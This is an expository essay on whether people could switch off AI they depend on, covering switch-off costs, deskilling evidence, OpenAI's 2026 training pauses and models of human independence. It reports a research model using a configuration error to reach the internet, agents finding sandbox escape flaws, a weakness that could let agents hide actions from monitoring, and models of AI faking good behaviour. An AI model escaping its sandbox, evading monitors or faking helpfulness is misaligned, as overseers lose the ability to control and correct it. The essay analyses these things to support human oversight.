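Members of a small workforce can also find and talk to one another more easily, and if nobody else can do their jobs, a few hundred might be able to stop everything. But even scarce workers can lose a strike. In August 1981, about 13,000 American air traffic controllers walked out illegally, and President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of them. Supervisors, military controllers and colleagues who hadn't joined the strike kept many flights going. The air traffic system took years to recover, but the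 government could withstand the disruption for longer than the controllers could go without their jobs.

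## How far people depend on machines, and whether they could switch them off

People's power over machines also depends on how well they could manage without them. People can switch off a machine they don't need as soon as it causes problems, but if hospitals and food supplies rely on it, people may tolerate many problems before switching it off.

### How people could drift into dependence

A well-known version of this worry comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the former mathematician known as the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and wounded many others over 17 years. In 1995 he threatened to send another bomb unless a newspaper printed his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*. The Washington Post published it that September.

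The inventor Ray Kurzweil later quoted part of Kaczynski's text in a book, naming him only on the next page. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read the passage there and was disturbed to find some merit in it. Joy reprinted it for a much wider audience in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), but called Kaczynski's actions murderous.

The passage assumes that machines can do everything better than people. In its scenario, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, without deliberately handing over power or having it seized. Meanwhile society grows more complicated, until nobody is clever enough to make the decisions that keep it running. By then people depend on the machines so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide".

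This resembles gradual disempowerment, in which each step also looks sensible to whoever takes it. But people can use a better method and still keep a worse one in reserve, as ships carry lifeboats. Kaczynski assumes they won't but doesn't explain why. The most likely reason is that reserves cost money and look wasteful until something goes wrong.

People may also stop noticing the change. When Joy asked his friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, about humans merging with robots, Hillis replied that it would come gradually and people would get used to it. He may be right, but people would also drift into depending on machines by getting used to them.

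### How the switch-off cost changes the decision

Suppose an AI system might do 1,000 units of harm, and switching it off would certainly prevent this. Switching off is worthwhile if

chance of harm × 1,000 > switch-off cost

If the harm a system might do is 1,000 times as great as the loss from switching it off, people should switch it off when the chance of harm is above 0.1%. If they come to rely on the system and that loss grows 100-fold, they should switch it off only when the chance is above 10%. They then have reason to ignore warnings they would once have acted on, even though the system is no safer.

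They also need much stronger evidence. Suppose they at first think the chance of harm is 1 in 10,000, then receive a warning. The last column shows how many times more likely that warning must be if the danger is real than if it isn't.

| Switch-off cost | Chance of harm that justifies stopping | How many times likelier the warning must be if the danger is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Above 0.1% | About 10 |
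| 10 | Above 1% | About 100 |
| 100 | Above 10% | About 1,100 |
| 500 | Above 50% | About 10,000 |
| 1,000 | Stopping never pays | No warning is enough |

Most warnings are less clear than the lower rows require. An AI agent breaking into another company's computers is strong evidence that it exceeds its permissions, but much weaker evidence that it is about to cause a catastrophe. In the last row, Kaczynski's case, people might have a switch that works perfectly and never use it.

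Switching off is harder to justify if it might fail. If it works only half the time, perhaps because copies are running elsewhere, losing 100 by switching off is justified only when the chance of harm is above 20%. Whoever controls the switch also has less reason to use it if others would suffer most of the harm. A company that expected to bear only a tenth of the harm would compare its losses from switching off with 100 instead of 1,000, so it would wait until the chance of harm was ten times as high.

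People can stop a system for a day instead of giving it up permanently. A short stop is less disruptive and leaves time to investigate a warning. If the warning turns out to be false, they lose a day's work, which is a much smaller loss than a catastrophe they can't undo.

### How much people rely on computers and on AI

People already rely heavily on ordinary computers. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. In October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted banks, games and messaging apps around the world for much of a day. Switching off advanced AI could cause far less disruption than losing computers or cloud services, as long as the other computers kept running.

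Some companies can manage for a while without most of their computers. In 2017, malicious software called NotPetya crippled the computer network of the shipping company Maersk. Its chairman later said that staff reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers in ten days, and that the company handled about 80% of its usual volume during that time, largely by hand. To rebuild the network, staff needed a copy of the data that controlled who could log in. The only surviving copy was in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the office before the attack.

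Reliance on advanced AI is newer. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper (Jackson, 2026), cites a Deloitte survey in which almost a quarter of companies were making at least moderate use of AI agents. Deloitte surveyed only companies that already used AI, so the share of all companies is probably lower. Only one in five of the surveyed companies said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Jackson adds that governments are rapidly adopting AI for everything from administration to defence.

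Adoption figures don't measure dependence. A company that uses an agent to draft reports can go back to asking its staff, provided it still employs them. A more useful measure is what happens when the AI disappears. Italy provided a small test in 2023, when OpenAI blocked Italian users from ChatGPT for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority acted against the service. Some users got around the block, and the country carried on much as before. But ChatGPT was only four months old then, and losing such systems now would presumably be more disruptive.

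Competition pushes companies to adopt AI, but it might also lead them to keep backups. Jackson expects damaging AI incidents to become normal, because engineers are adding unpredictable agents to systems that are already complicated and tightly connected. If so, a company or country that adopts AI later but copes better with its failures could overtake one that adopted it first. This gives managers a selfish reason to pay for backups, though they might not see it until after an expensive failure.

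### Whether people lose their skills

A backup plan that relies on people works only if they can still do the job. Earlier evidence from aviation suggested that professionals can rely too much on automation, and there is now some evidence from medicine about reliance on AI.

In late 2021, four Polish centres began using AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Doctors used it for only some patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes how Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

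Before the doctors started using the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards they found one in 22.4% of 648, a fall of about a fifth. Fortune (2025) reports that the result surprised Romańczyk, who suspected the doctors had come to rely on the AI.

The study wasn't a randomised comparison of doctors who did and didn't use AI, so something other than AI may explain the result. The patient groups differed somewhat in sex and sedation. The researchers adjusted for these differences but didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. Detection of the more dangerous adenomas hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in this study.

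*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

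| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland: 19 experienced | 28.4% | Not compared | 22.4%, while still using AI for other patients |
| Norway: 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Norway: 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The Norwegian trial showed no significant loss of skill, but it was too small to rule one out. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

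Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of skill may fade once doctors have to work without AI. In that case, a sudden shutdown would do the most damage in the first weeks or months. This is somewhat reassuring for colonoscopy, where experienced doctors had learned the skill before AI was available, but it may not apply to people who have never done their job without AI.

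These tools are also narrow image-recognition systems, and doctors can give them up fairly easily. Zhou says her unit at Stanford tried one for three months, found no improvement and stopped using it.

### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

AI companies can still stop some of their most advanced work. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it was slowing the release of a new model, Astra, because of its hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing progress on one of its models for that reason.

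On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused some training. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity risk. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the pause lasted two weeks and covered certain frontier training, including some for Astra. Engineers used the time to isolate the training systems better and expand monitoring.

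Much of OpenAI's work continued. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products were under way by the time OpenAI announced the pause. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

The next pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, with internet access blocked. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days, which implies it began around 20 September. However, NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training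 AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to 2 September.

OpenAI relied on AI even when repairing its defences. It had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and The Straits Times reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents prevent hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups hadn't verified this.

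These pauses show that a company can stop a model when doing so causes little disruption outside the company. Fortune quotes OpenAI as saying that it "incurred great cost", but no hospital had to close because a training run stopped. Customers don't yet depend on a model that is still in training. Stopping one that already ran payrolls and power grids would be much harder.

OpenAI also chose to stop, and a company under more pressure might not. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but Axios reports that the company rolled back this commitment in February 2026.

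### Why an off switch may not be enough

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people can often switch off a model running on known computers. But people can rely on this only if they notice the danger in time, find everything that contributes to it and stop it without creating a greater hazard.

If an AI system at a bank has been approving fraudulent payments, switching it off prevents further approvals but doesn't bring back the money. The damage may keep spreading if other banks' software has already acted on those payments. And if several companies run copies of the system, somebody has to persuade them all to switch their copies off.

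The paper's section on human dependence describes how a bank could lose control without losing any formal powers. Its managers would still own the computers and have the legal right to unplug them. But if nobody remembered how to process payments another way, unplugging them would stop people's wages from being paid. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore think what matters is whether people could take a task back in practice.

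They recommend keeping independent backup systems, maintaining staff expertise, and rehearsing the switch to the backup. The backup must not fail for the same reason as the main system. Maersk's copy in Ghana survived because it was disconnected. If a bank's backup used the same AI model as its main system, both might approve the same fraudulent payments.

The paper lists six things that affect whether people can intervene in a process: whether they can locate it, see what it is doing, get authority to act, and isolate the parts involved; how much they depend on it; and what backup they have. The list is conceptual, with no data and no way to weigh the items, but it helps explain OpenAI's pauses. The company owned the systems, had the authority to stop training, and could carry on with other work. It was less able to see what its agents were doing, as the monitoring flaw shows.

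Automatic cut-offs could help when machines act too fast for people to follow. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that these cut-offs can work before anyone understands the problem. But if switching a machine off causes large losses, so does each false alarm, which gives the operator a reason to make the cut-off less sensitive or remove it.

### How much independence people would need

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, MIT researchers Lo and Zhao (2026) ask whether people would keep enough independence to control AI if nobody required them to. They use a model of evolution in which AI systems spread when people deploy and copy them, and habits spread among people who do well.

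In the model, people can either rely on AI or keep the ability to manage without it. Independence reduces their success in normal times by a fraction *c*. In each human generation there is a probability *p* that AI fails badly, and then only the independent people succeed. Over time, the share of people who stay independent settles at

*p* / *c*

or at 100% if *p* is larger than *c*. Independence works like insurance here, and people buy more of it when it is cheap or when failures are common.

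Control requires independence too, because people who can't manage without AI can't credibly restrict it. Lo and Zhao assume that people's power to limit the spread of selfish AI systems is proportional to the share of people who can manage without AI. In their example, people give up 30% to be independent, and a fully independent population could halve a selfish system's growth. An AI system loses 20% of its growth by helping people, so selfish systems spread faster than helpful ones unless people can cut selfish systems' growth by more than 20%. That requires more than 40% of people to be independent.

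| Chance of a bad AI failure per human generation | Share of people who stay independent | Penalty they can impose | Enough to favour helpful AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 2% | No |
| 5% | 17% | 8% | No |
| 12% | 40% | 20% | Just short |
| 20% | 67% | 33% | Yes |
| 30% or more | 100% | 50% | Yes |

People become less able to control AI as it becomes more reliable. When it rarely fails, they have little reason to keep up their skills, so they lose them. The share *p*/*c* also leaves out the value of control. A person who stays independent bears the whole burden of doing so, while everyone benefits from better-behaved AI.

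More frequent generations of AI could offset this, because each brings another chance of failure. If that chance is 1%, 13 AI generations within one human generation are enough to keep people in control, which means a new one about every two years if a human generation is 25 years. If the chance is 0.2%, it takes 64, or a new one about every five months. Nobody knows which failure rate is realistic, especially for failures as severe as the model assumes.

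The power to punish AI systems isn't enough either, because people misjudge which ones deserve it. In another of Lo and Zhao's examples, where people misjudge one system in ten, penalties between about 12% and 56% favour systems that really help people. Selfish systems do better below that range, and above it systems do better by faking good behaviour, because people still punish some honest systems by mistake but not successful fakes.

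AI systems might not keep behaving well after people lose control of them. If helpfulness reduces an AI system's growth by 5%, and people support all systems equally, the ratio of fully helpful systems to selfish ones would fall by about 92% over 50 AI generations. People could prevent this by continuing to favour helpful systems, but only if they could tell which systems were helpful.

Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. They chose the numbers to illustrate the model. People can also change their laws much faster than habits evolve. They also assume that everyone who relies on AI fails when it does, which is extreme. Maersk, for example, still moved most of its cargo after losing most of its computers. But milder failures would make independence less valuable as insurance, so people in the model would keep even less of it.

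Researchers face the same choice between doing the work themselves and relying on AI. Lo and Zhao used ChatGPT and Claude to extend their model, derive several of its results and draft text, which they reviewed and edited. Checking a derivation probably preserves some of the skill needed to produce one, but perhaps not all.

They conclude that institutions may have to preserve more independence than individuals would choose. In 2015, for example, the US Naval Academy brought back lessons in navigating by the stars, years after dropping them, partly because an enemy might disrupt GPS. Hospitals could require doctors to do some examinations without AI. But the Polish doctors were already doing that and, if the study is right, still got worse.
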